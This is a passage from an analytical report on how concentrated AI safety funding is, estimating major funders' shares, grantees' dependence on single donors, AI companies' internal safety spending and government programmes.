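Some of the forecasts for other funders are probably too high. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers animal welfare and democracy. Astralis wrote of "mobilising" about $100 million in 2026, but its goal for 2027 is to make $100 million in grants. Part of the 2026 figure may therefore be money raised but not yet granted. To meet the forecast, GTR would have to grant $10 million in the three and a half months after its launch.

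Coefficient Giving's own $1 billion may be too high as well. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including the more than $150 million it had already given to biosecurity. If both figures count the same kind of commitment, AI safety can have received at most about $850 million. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would be consistent with this lower figure. But Coefficient Giving applies the forecast to its AI work and reports biosecurity separately.

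| Assumption for 2026 | Top share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Every funder gives what it expects | 54% | 3.0 |
| Coefficient Giving gives $850 million | 50% | 3.4 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million | 58% | 2.8 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 62% | 2.4 |
| Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis give half | 61% | 2.5 |
| Both of the last two | 71% | 1.9 |

The last row matches the 2025 result, so the apparent fall in concentration depends on money from four organisations. None of them has published a 2026 total that could confirm it.

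### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify, because it has enormous assets and only some of its programmes concern AI safety. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's latest tax filing, which shows $41 million of grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025, an average of about $200,000 each. Most of the money probably came from the foundation's first fund for community nonprofits, so Manifund's figure of zero for AI safety in 2025 looks right. Even if all $41 million counted as AI safety funding, Coefficient Giving's share that year would fall only from 71% to 67%.

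The foundation has since grown quickly. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report from early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion of grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. These figures cover all causes, and at least $275 million of the foundation's announced grants have little to do with AI safety:

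- $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, which Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, calls the foundation's first grants in the life sciences
- more than $125 million for scientific datasets, according to Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*
- $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, listed in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

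If all three are part of the $1 billion, at most $725 million is left for AI resilience and everything else, including a programme on jobs. Counting the whole remainder as AI safety would cut Coefficient Giving's share to 43%, but that is an extreme case, because even AI resilience includes protection against biological threats and work on how AI affects young people. Until the foundation publishes a list, it is best to report Coefficient Giving's share both with the foundation's expected $250 million (54%) and without it (62%).

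### What moved the numbers

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Those commitments raise its expected share for 2026 from 43% to about 54%. Counting $30 million for Astralis in 2025, its share for 2024 to 2026 is 57%.

Coefficient Giving grew in 2025 partly to catch up. It admitted that October that it had been slow to respond as better AI models made technical safety research more productive. In 2026 it gave two more reasons for growing: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donors may need organisations that are ready to spend their money.

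Procedural changes also helped. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Its staff also encourage strong grantees to ask for more, especially for computing and salaries.

Other funders expect to grow even faster from a smaller base. The table uses Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 because its 2026 forecast covers the same programmes.

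| $ million | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 | 649 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Longview | 60 | 200 | 140 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Astralis | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| All others | 74 | 202 | 128 |
| Total | 545 | 1,852 | 1,307 |

Coefficient Giving supplies almost exactly half of the increase. That is less than the 64% share it had in 2025 on this basis, so its share falls, by ten percentage points. Measured from the 71% in the yearly series, the fall is 17 points. The seven-point difference comes from the different scope of the $409 million and from adding Astralis to the 2025 total.

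### Pledges after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its founders, its employees and the company itself have promised to give away a large part of their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms. The employees' and founders' amounts in the table are Canelakes's figures, rescaled to the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share.

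| Source | Value, $ billion | When the shares can move | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 74 | No timetable for giving | The company has already put in the shares |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | 70 | Mostly from spring 2027 | Pledged, with a match of up to 3 to 1 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | 118 | Partly from May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Not legally binding |

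The $262 billion total is about 140 times what all the funders above expect to give to AI safety in 2026. None of it belongs in the 2026 row, because most holders can't yet sell or donate their shares, and many employees will probably put theirs into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying out.

The pledge's value also changes without anyone giving anything. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price. Four weeks later, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put it at $112 billion.

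The Public Benefit Fund may give little to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep its safety research in-house and use the fund for other giving, possibly including help for workers displaced by AI. The founders and employees haven't settled on causes, and nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for this money.

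Suppose that in 2027 existing funders repeat their expected 2026 giving, and that Anthropic's founders and employees add *N* million dollars for AI safety. If a fraction *c* of the new money goes through Coefficient Giving, its share is

(1,000 + *cN*) / (1,852 + *N*).

The share rises only if *c* is above 54%, the share before the new money arrives. The next table assumes that founders and employees give away 10% of their pledged stock each year, the payout rate used in the widely quoted forecast of $37 billion a year in new AI philanthropy.

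| New money for AI safety | None through Coefficient Giving | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion (employees give a tenth of their payout) | 39% | 53% | 67% |
| $1.9 billion (founders also give a tenth) | 27% | 52% | 77% |
| $4.7 billion (both groups give a quarter) | 15% | 51% | 87% |

The right-hand column would require very fast growth. In the middle row, Coefficient Giving would have to commit $2.9 billion in 2027, nearly three times its 2026 forecast. Lewars doubts that a large funder can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving forecasts that its AI commitments will nearly triple in 2026, but it says that staff time is the main limit on its work. Pollard reports that Berger told a public discussion in July that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to be "overwhelmingly dominant".

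Counting by donor gives a different result. If Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the whole $1 billion that Coefficient Giving already gives, their share would be 27% in the middle row, however much of the new money Coefficient Giving handled. That figure excludes the couple's own stake in Anthropic, which a spokesperson told the *New York Times* they had moved to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025. Grants from that nonprofit would raise the couple's share if the grants could be identified.

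No single founder is likely to replace Moskovitz and Tuna as the largest funder. If the seven founders hold equal stakes and pay out 10% a year, each would have about $1.7 billion to give annually and would need to put 59% of it into AI safety to reach $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation could become the largest funder more easily, by giving AI safety 1% of its $167 billion. That would be $1.67 billion, or 51% of the 2026 total adjusted for that grantmaking. The top donor's share would then be only slightly below its expected 2026 level, despite the change of top donor.

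## Checking the result from the recipients' side

The shares so far come from funders' lists and show how much of the field's money one donor supplies. Another way to measure concentration is to calculate how much of each organisation's income comes from its largest donor. The two methods can give very different results.

Two hypothetical fields each receive $100 million a year. In the first, four donors each pay the whole $25 million budget of a different organisation. In the second, one donor pays the whole $70 million budget of a single laboratory, and three other donors each give $2 million to each of five small groups.

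| Measure | Four separate donors | One dominant donor |
|---|---|---|
| Top-donor share of the field | 25% | 70% |
| Largest donor's share of income, median organisation | 100% | 33% |
| The same, weighted by money | 100% | 80% |

The field with four separate donors looks diverse when measured by total money, but each organisation would lose all its funding if its donor left. The field with one dominant donor looks concentrated by the same measure, although five of its six organisations get no money from that donor.

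The money-weighted mean can never be lower than the field's top-donor share if both use the same grants. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be what donor *i* gives organisation *j*, with donor 1 the largest in the field. Each organisation's largest gift is at least as big as its gift from donor 1, so

Σⱼ maxᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≥ Σⱼ *x*₁ⱼ.

Dividing both sides by the field's total gives the two measures. If a sample's weighted mean is well below the field-wide share, either the sample is missing some of the largest donor's main grantees or one set of records is wrong.

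### How to do it

1. Choose the organisations before looking at their donors. Mix large and small ones, and include some that don't rely on the largest funder.
2. Take each one's total income from its annual reports and tax returns, keeping donations, contracts and investment income apart.
3. Look for the organisation in funders' lists and tax returns, and trace regranted money as before. Trace does part of this work, because Manifund includes recipients' own disclosures among its sources.
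4. Add up at least three years where possible.
5. Where some money has no known donor, give a lower and an upper bound, as when tracing regranted money.
6. Report the median, which describes a typical organisation, and the money-weighted mean, which describes a typical dollar.

### What American tax returns hide

American charities report their large donors to the IRS, but the public copies of their returns leave out the names. In Siviq's copy of FAR.AI's 2024 return, the word "restricted" replaces the donor's name, address and amount.

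Funders' returns name recipients, but the totals that free search tools compile from them need checking. Kindora's *FAR AI INC* gives a total of $5.4 million, but the first four rows of the table below it add up to $20.6 million. The largest row is $14.6 million from National Philanthropic Trust, which administers donor-advised funds, so we don't know whose money it was.

### The public support test

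One part of the return does give a clue about large donors. A charity that lives on donations normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public or from government. Otherwise it risks being classed as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The calculation counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support. If *T* is total support, including investment income, and *g*ᵢ is what donor *i* gave, then

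score = (all gifts − Σᵢ max(0, *g*ᵢ − 0.02*T*)) / *T*.

If one donor supplies a share *s* of a charity's support and everyone else gives small amounts, the charity's score is 1.02 − *s*. A charity that gets 80% of its money from one foundation scores 22% and fails the main test. It would pass if the foundation's share were below about 69%. With a score of at least 10%, it can still qualify if it shows in other ways that it is publicly supported.

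MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) reports a score of 66% for 2020–2024, down from 74% a year earlier. MIRI's total support was $18.07 million, so the limit per donor was $361,000, and gifts above the limit totaled $4.38 million. Even if one donor gave all of that excess, that donor gave at most $4.74 million, or 26% of the total.

That looks like a healthy spread of donors, but the test has three gaps:

- It leaves out "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows contributions of $25.8 million in 2021, while the support test counts only $5.3 million. The missing $20.5 million is close to the $19.6 million of cryptocurrency that MIRI received that year from an anonymous donor and Vitalik Buterin. Including it would lower the score to about 38%.
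- The limit doesn't apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities. A donor who gives through a donor-advised fund can therefore supply most of an organisation's money without lowering its score.
- New charities don't have to compute a score for their first five years. FAR.AI's return claims this exemption.

A low score is therefore a strong sign that a recipient depends on a few large donors, but a high score doesn't rule this out, because it may only reflect money that came through an intermediary.

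### Seven organisations

The table covers seven organisations with usable figures. It counts by grantmaker, except for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose money probably traces back to Buterin.

| Organisation | Largest source | Years | Money counted, $ million | Share from largest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Buterin, probably | 2025 | 45.7 | 99% |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | 2024–2025 | 17.7 | 72% |
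| Center for AI Safety | Good Ventures | 2023–2024 | 13.0 | 71% |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving | 2022–2025 | 63.4 | 45–76% |
| MIRI | Anonymous donor | 2020–2024 | 36.8 | 42% |
| METR | The Audacious Project, probably | 2024 | 13.6 | About 42% |
| BlueDot | Coefficient Giving, probably | All to September 2026 | 71 | 36–100% |

The median is between 45% and 72%, and the money-weighted mean is between 55% and 79%. These ranges cover only the uncertainty about FAR.AI and BlueDot. The mean is weighted by the totals in the table, so organisations with longer records count for more than they should.

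Redwood Research and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, would be natural additions to this check. Both get money from Coefficient Giving, but working out its share of their funding would also require their total income.

Epoch AI has the most detailed public list of donors, *Funders*, which lists every donor of $70,000 or more since 2022, with dates and nearly all the amounts. Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of the $50.1 million itemised, or 96%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is listed as a separate funder that gave $646,000, but $542,000 of that was Dustin Moskovitz's money.

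The list overstates Epoch AI's dependence on Coefficient Giving because it leaves out income from contracts. Epoch AI (2026) reports raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, which implies about $7.4 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving's share of these totals was 56% in 2024 and 83% in 2025. The 83% may be too high, because the listed donations leave only about $0.3 million of the 2025 total for small gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant, and 13 commissioned projects and consultations, which seems too little.

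**FAR.AI** lists five principal supporters, but Coefficient Giving's $28.7 million award could be as much as 96% of the 2025 commitments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* doesn't give amounts for the five. Another of them, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), started with an Open Philanthropy grant, so some of its money may have the same origin.

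Coefficient Giving's share of FAR.AI's funding is less clear over the longer period. FAR.AI reported $33.4 million of support from 2022 through 2024, and according to records, two administrators of donor-advised funds sent it $19.4 million. Adding the 2025 commitments gives the $63.4 million in the table. Coefficient Giving's share of that total is 45% if it directed none of the earlier money, and 76% if it directed everything that came through the two administrators.

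The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, shows why a single year is a poor guide. According to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, Good Ventures supplied 86% of the centre's recorded grants in 2023 and none in 2024. The timing of one $5.16 million grant is also uncertain. Grantable dates it to 2023, apparently because Good Ventures' financial year ended that June. If the centre booked it in 2022, the grant made up 77% of the $6.66 million of revenue that Cause IQ lists for that year. The grant records also leave out gifts from individuals, so Good Ventures' share of the centre's full income was probably lower than 71%.

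**METR**, which tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, is the clearest case of a large group funded mostly by donors other than Coefficient Giving. It names more than a dozen supporters, and Coefficient Giving isn't one of them. Some of Moskovitz's money may still reach METR through SFF, which is on the list.

METR's first large institutional grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations* puts METR's part at about $17 million. If that was spread evenly over three years, which is a guess, each year's portion would be 42% of the $13.6 million of revenue listed in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Over two years, it would be 62%.

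Some groups limit funding from particular kinds of donor. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, had earlier said that it would accept such donations if they made up less than half of its funding. FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10%, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. Neither rule prevents a group from depending on a single foundation.

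### Do grantees get 80% of their money from one donor?

Benjamin Todd wrote in 2024 that organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money often received 80% of their funding from that one donor. The comparable single-year figures are 83% for Epoch AI in 2025, 86% for the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and up to 96% for FAR.AI's commitments in 2025. Over two or more years, the shares fall to 71–72% for Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, and to between 45% and 76% for FAR.AI. Todd's 80% is therefore plausible for a year with a large grant but probably too high as a long-run average. It doesn't apply to METR, MIRI or FLI, whose largest donors are other people or organisations.

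Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees aim to get less than half of their money from one source, but Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety each get far more than half from one. If a grantee limits one donor to a fraction *f* of its income, each dollar from other sources lets it accept *f* / (1 − *f*) dollars from that donor. At 50%, this gives the one-to-one match mentioned earlier. Epoch AI raised about $1.7 million from other sources in 2025, so a 50% limit would have allowed it to accept only about $1.7 million from Coefficient Giving instead of $8.6 million.

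With a limit of 80% of funding from the main donor, each outside dollar would allow four dollars from that donor. A grantee that lowers its limit from 80% to 50% therefore has to raise four times as much elsewhere to accept the same grant. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage outside fundraising, but a match only helps if other donors want to give.

### Could another funder step in?

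Jack Lewars argues that the true test of over-concentration is how much grantees rely on a funder, as well as the number and size of funders. He suggests asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left, and thinks the answer is often no.

One way to apply this test is to compare half of the grantee's annual budget with what other funders have given a single organisation. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, so a new majority funder would have needed to give just over $2.5 million. SFF had given one institute $4 million the year before, so a grant of that size was possible. Epoch AI has since become harder to rescue because its main donor helped it grow. In October 2026, it recorded $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving for the first year of its new grant. If its budget grows to match, a replacement would have to give more than $11 million a year, or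 a third of what Jaan Tallinn put into SFF's 2026 main round. Longview Philanthropy or the OpenAI Foundation could afford that if their forecasts hold, but it is unknown whether they would want to.

The answer also depends on how many grantees lose their funding at once. Other funders could probably save a few popular groups. But if Coefficient Giving stopped all its AI safety grants, replacing even half of the $409 million it gave in 2025 would take $205 million, more than the $164 million that all other funders combined gave that year.

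The Center for AI Safety is a partial real-world test. It received $9.2 million from Good Ventures in 2023, but its largest recorded source in 2024 was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $1.05 million. Late filings could explain the lack of a recorded Good Ventures grant in 2024, but Todd also wrote that year that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding the centre. No funder in the public records replaced more than about an eighth of the money, although the centre continued to operate. METR's $13.6 million suggests that a well-known group can raise much more.

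Reserves determine how long an organisation has to replace a lost funder. At their 2024 rates of spending, METR's net assets would last about eight months and MIRI's 28 months. FAR.AI's would last 31 months, but only 11 without the money that donors had restricted to particular purposes or later years. MIRI raised $0.6 million in donations in 2024 and spent $6.5 million, so it was living mostly on earlier gifts, and its income figures for that year show little about whose money kept it going.

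### Who is missing from the sample

All seven organisations survived long enough to leave usable records. A group that closed because its only donor withdrew would have had a share of 100%, so leaving out failures probably makes the field look less dependent than it was. Groups that never got funding have no share to compute, but they may be the most affected by a dominant funder's judgement.

Very new groups are also hard to include because many begin under a fiscal sponsor, as Epoch AI and FAR.AI did, and the sponsor reports their income on its own tax return. University centres have a similar problem, and some publish only ranges. CSET's *Funding Policy*, for example, groups donors into bands such as $2,500–$14,999, so readers can't calculate a donor's exact share.

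One missing organisation can matter more than all of these. Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution in 2026. If Resolution has no other donors, adding it would raise the sample's money-weighted mean from 55–79% to 72–87%. The original range extends well below 71%, the share of the field's funding that Coefficient Giving supplied in 2025. A likely reason is that the sample leaves out Coefficient Giving's largest grantees.

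Researchers could build a better sample by taking every organisation that received a grant in a given year, such as 2022, and tracking them all over the following years, including those that closed. Adding rejected applicants would require funders to share their lists of declined proposals. For organisations without public accounts, researchers could use a short survey to ask what percentage of their funding comes from their largest donor, without asking for the donor's name.

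## Adding what AI companies spend on safety

The totals so far leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety work. The companies probably spent between $50 million and $770 million on it in 2025. The range is wide because nobody outside them knows which of their staff count as safety staff or how much each one costs.

Company accounts usually sort costs by function, such as research or sales, so they don't list safety spending separately. Much of the work also serves both safety and the product. McAleese, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, counts OpenAI's invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback among the industry's contributions to safety. This method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also made chatbots good enough to sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's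 public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI, which, taken literally, would make its entire budget safety spending.

### The headcount method

The usual way around this is to count people and multiply by what they cost:

company spending = *N* × (*kw* + *e*) + *C*,

where *N* is the number of full-time safety staff, *w* their average salary, *k* a factor for benefits, offices and other overheads, *e* the yearly value of the shares each person receives, and *C* any computing that *k* doesn't cover.

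McAleese used a simpler version for 2023, without *e* or *C*, to estimate what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, so he used a factor of about two. For a $300,000 salary, the total would be $480,000 at MIRI's ratio, $990,000 at Redwood's and $600,000 at McAleese's.

| Company, 2023 | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Total, $ million |
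|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture, a startup | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |
| All four | | | | 32 (19–54) |

The four companies' combined range is narrower than the sum of their separate ranges ($12–73 million) because they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Adding the $32 million to the 2023 total lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 41%, or to between 34% and 46% across the range. McAleese thought his estimate was conservative, since companies probably use much more computing than nonprofits do.

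### Low, middle and high estimates for 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of people working on AI safety worldwide, lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These are the compiler's guesses at the number of full-time staff, based on the companies' research agendas and publications. In the comments, one reader put DeepMind's team at more than 40. Another noticed that the compiler kept revising the counts for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the current count of the whole field might be 50–100% too low.

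Anthropic's growth also makes its figure look low. McAleese's table gives the company 164 employees, so a safety team of 10–40 was 6–24% of its staff. By late 2025 it had about 2,300 employees, according to Fortune, and 40 people would be less than 2%. Anthropic was hiring many salespeople and support engineers, so the percentage should have fallen, but probably not that far. Job advertisements aren't enough to determine the team's size because, as Epoch AI points out, one listing may lead to ten hires or none.

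A Bloomberg column by Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated safety staffing at the leading companies and reached a much higher count. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the result as about 373 people among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI has about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together. That is 2.4 times the lower count for those two companies, but the ratio for OpenAI is 13, so the two counts probably define safety work differently. Mentat complains that the 373 has no stated definition.

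Salaries are harder to update, because the 2023 figures above are the latest in any of these estimates. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers far exceeded supply, so pay has probably risen since 2023. Shares matter too, since Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars' worth to charity. The overhead factor shouldn't apply to shares, because an office costs the same whatever the company's stock is worth.

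Computing is the least certain item. *AI*, a newsletter on Anthropic's prospectus (Parekh, 2026), puts the company's commitments at about $800 billion. At close to that scale, even a tiny percentage matters. A company that spent $5 billion a year on computing and used 2% of it for safety research would add $100 million to the total, about twice the low estimate for all the companies combined.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
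|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | 140 | 170 |
| Staff at OpenAI | 15 | 30 | 200 |
| Staff at Meta | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Staff at xAI | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All safety staff | 90 | 180 | 383 |
| Salary and overheads per person, $ million | 0.4–0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shares per person, $ million | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Extra computing per person, $ million | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total, $ million | 48 | 180 | 766 |

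The low estimate uses McAleese's 2023 costs per person, with Meta's set equal to OpenAI's. The middle estimate doubles the number of staff and assumes a $500,000 salary with an overhead factor of two. That salary is a guess, as are the amounts for shares and computing in the high estimate. The high staff count dates from March 2026, so it probably overstates the size of the teams during 2025. Anthropic had grown to about 3,000 employees by May, according to *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's (2026) chart of the company's leadership.

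All three estimates leave out smaller companies that specialise in safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 29 people at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and 10 at Conjecture. At $0.5 million per person, they would add about $20 million.

### Which company work counts

A workable rule is to count work that the company would drop or shrink if severe harm from advanced AI were not a concern. Applying it requires judging the company's motives, but the result is fairly clear in common cases.

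Training a model to follow instructions mostly fails the rule, because customers won't pay for a model that ignores their instructions. The cost of running that training on each new model should not count, but research into when the training fails should, such as studies of whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

Security spending is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving includes security grants in its AI total, so leaving out all of the companies' security spending would be inconsistent. But any company spends money to protect its trade secrets, so the part to count is the extra cost of stopping a capable thief, such as a foreign government, from stealing a dangerous model.

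Spending on safeguards against misuse also needs to be split, because a filter that blocks help with biological weapons counts as safety and one that catches spam or copyright violations doesn't. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes the nonprofit METR among safety organisations because it tests models for dangerous abilities, so a company's own pre-release tests for those abilities should count too, though its tests of speed or accuracy should not.

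If half of OpenAI's 200 people did work that the rule excludes, the high estimate of company spending would fall by $200 million, to $566 million. The source for the lower count also lists ten governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind. If they work on policy for advanced AI, they belong in the total and would add about $10 million to the low estimate.

### Grants and computing for outsiders

Companies also support safety researchers they don't employ. This spending is much easier to see, because companies announce it.

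| Programme | Announced | Value | What recipients get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | $10 million or more | Research grants |
| OpenAI's fast grants | December 2023 | $10 million | Research grants |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | September 2026 | $5 million | Researchers' hours, model access, travel and experts' time |
| Nvidia's pledge to Britain | October 2026 | $250 million over five years | Computing |

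OpenAI's fast grants were open to university laboratories, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals. Adding them to the 2023 total of $80.3 million lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 51%. They change the share this much only because the field was small that year.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its fund paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, according to Manifund, and now appears to be winding down. Under the rule for gifts to grantmakers, the money counts when it reaches researchers. If the fund granted $5 million in 2025, including those grants lowers Coefficient Giving's share by less than a percentage point.

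Some joint programmes don't disclose how much the company contributed. In 2026 Google DeepMind ran a call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems with Schmidt Sciences, a British government agency and others. It offered up to $10 million in total, with no breakdown by funder. Crediting it all to DeepMind would overstate the company's giving and could count Schmidt Sciences' money twice.

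Fellowships include both grant money and internal spending. When a company pays an outside researcher to spend a few months with its safety team, the stipend belongs with the grants because outsiders can apply for it. The time staff spend supervising the fellow belongs with internal spending. An estimator also has to check that the headcount doesn't already include the fellows.

### Is donated computing worth its list price?

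Nvidia's computing power is meant for British academic laboratories, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). British cloud companies are due to supply it, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

If the $250 million is a list price, it probably exceeds what the computing costs Nvidia, since large buyers rarely pay list price and Nvidia makes the chips. The computing's value to recipients depends on what they would otherwise have bought. Suppose a laboratory planned to spend $300,000 of its own money on computing and receives $500,000 worth for free. The first $300,000 is as good as cash, because the laboratory can spend its own $300,000 on staff instead. The remaining $200,000 of computing is worth less to the laboratory than its price, since otherwise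 the laboratory would have planned to buy it. The gift is therefore worth between $300,000 and $500,000 to the laboratory.

Computing is better measured here by its value to the recipient, because the series is about who supports the field. That value usually can't be observed, so computing should have its own column and the share should appear at both full and half price. For 2026, the discount matters less than how the five years of Nvidia's pledge are counted. Counting one year of the pledge lowers Coefficient Giving's expected share from 54% to 53% at either price. Counting the whole pledge in 2026, as with the other commitments, lowers it to 48% at full price and 51% at half price.

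The Mercor fund raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Part of its $5 million pays for the time of experts from Mercor's own platform, and Mercor presumably sets the price.

### The 2025 share with companies included

The next table counts each company as the source of its own spending. The high estimate splits the 170 people at Anthropic and DeepMind evenly between the two companies.

| Company spending added | $ million | New total, $ million | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number of funders |
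|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 573 | 71% | 1.9 |
| Grants to outsiders only | 5 | 578 | 71% | 1.9 |
| Low estimate of internal spending | 48 | 621 | 66% | 2.2 |
| Middle estimate | 180 | 753 | 54% | 3.1 |
| High estimate | 766 | 1,339 | 31% | 4.6 |

Coefficient Giving supplied less than half of total safety funding if the companies spent more than about $245 million on safety. They would reach that amount by employing 245 safety staff at $1 million each, or 123 at $2 million each.

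In the high estimate, OpenAI spends $400 million, $9 million less than Coefficient Giving. At a slightly higher cost per person, OpenAI would be the field's largest funder, even without counting the separate OpenAI Foundation. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but it's hard to put much weight on it because it requires both the broad staff count and several guesses about costs.

### Does company spending belong in the total?

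The main reason to include company spending is that it pays for the same kind of work as grants do. A study of how a model hides its reasoning is equally useful whether the researcher works at Redwood Research or Anthropic. Leaving companies out can also make work seem to have stopped when it hasn't. In his 2017 estimate for AI Impacts, Farquhar noted that several key researchers had recently moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A series that covers only grants would show their funding ending when they changed jobs, even though they were still doing safety research.

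However, adding company spending also distorts the comparison. Farquhar warned that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much without necessarily producing ten times as much. Counting people avoids this problem. Of the 604 technical safety staff in the 2025 field count, 15% worked at the four large companies. Using the high estimate of company staff instead raises that share to 43%. The companies' share of the money ranges more widely, from 8% to 57%.

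The argument for leaving company spending out is that outsiders can't apply for it. If a policy group loses its Coefficient Giving grant, it can't apply for the money OpenAI spends on salaries instead, so a fall in the top-donor share from 71% to 54% wouldn't make the group's funding any more secure. Some groups, such as FAR.AI, limit what they take from AI companies. A company can also stop its researchers from publishing or close a team when its priorities change.

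The main series is meant to show how much the field's organisations depend on one funder, so it should include companies' grants to outsiders but not what they spend on their own staff. Internal spending matters more for estimating how much of all safety work would stop if Coefficient Giving stopped funding. A second series can show this as a band, from 31% to 66% for 2025. For 2026, adding the low and high estimates of internal spending to the expected total gives 38–53%, though the companies' teams have probably grown since the low count.

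## Adding government and academic money

Like company money, public money is divided between grants that outside researchers can apply for and pay for in-house staff, in this case at government institutes. In 2025, one British institute's budget was larger than all the open public grants counted below combined. Adding both kinds of public money lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 71% to between 57% and 60%. Counting university research could lower it further, but estimates of what that research costs differ by a factor of almost 300.

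### The main public programmes

| Programme | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Staff, tests of AI models, in-house research |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Launched July 2025 | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million, computing |
| AI Security Institute Challenge Fund | £5 million | 2025 | Grants of up to £200,000 |
| Earlier UK safety grants | £8.5 million | 2024 | Research by teams based in Britain |
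| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Mathematical methods for proving that systems are safe |
| NSF safety programme | $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy | 2023 and 2024 | Research at American universities and nonprofits |
| AI Forge | About $1.5 million per award | 2026 | Research led by American universities |

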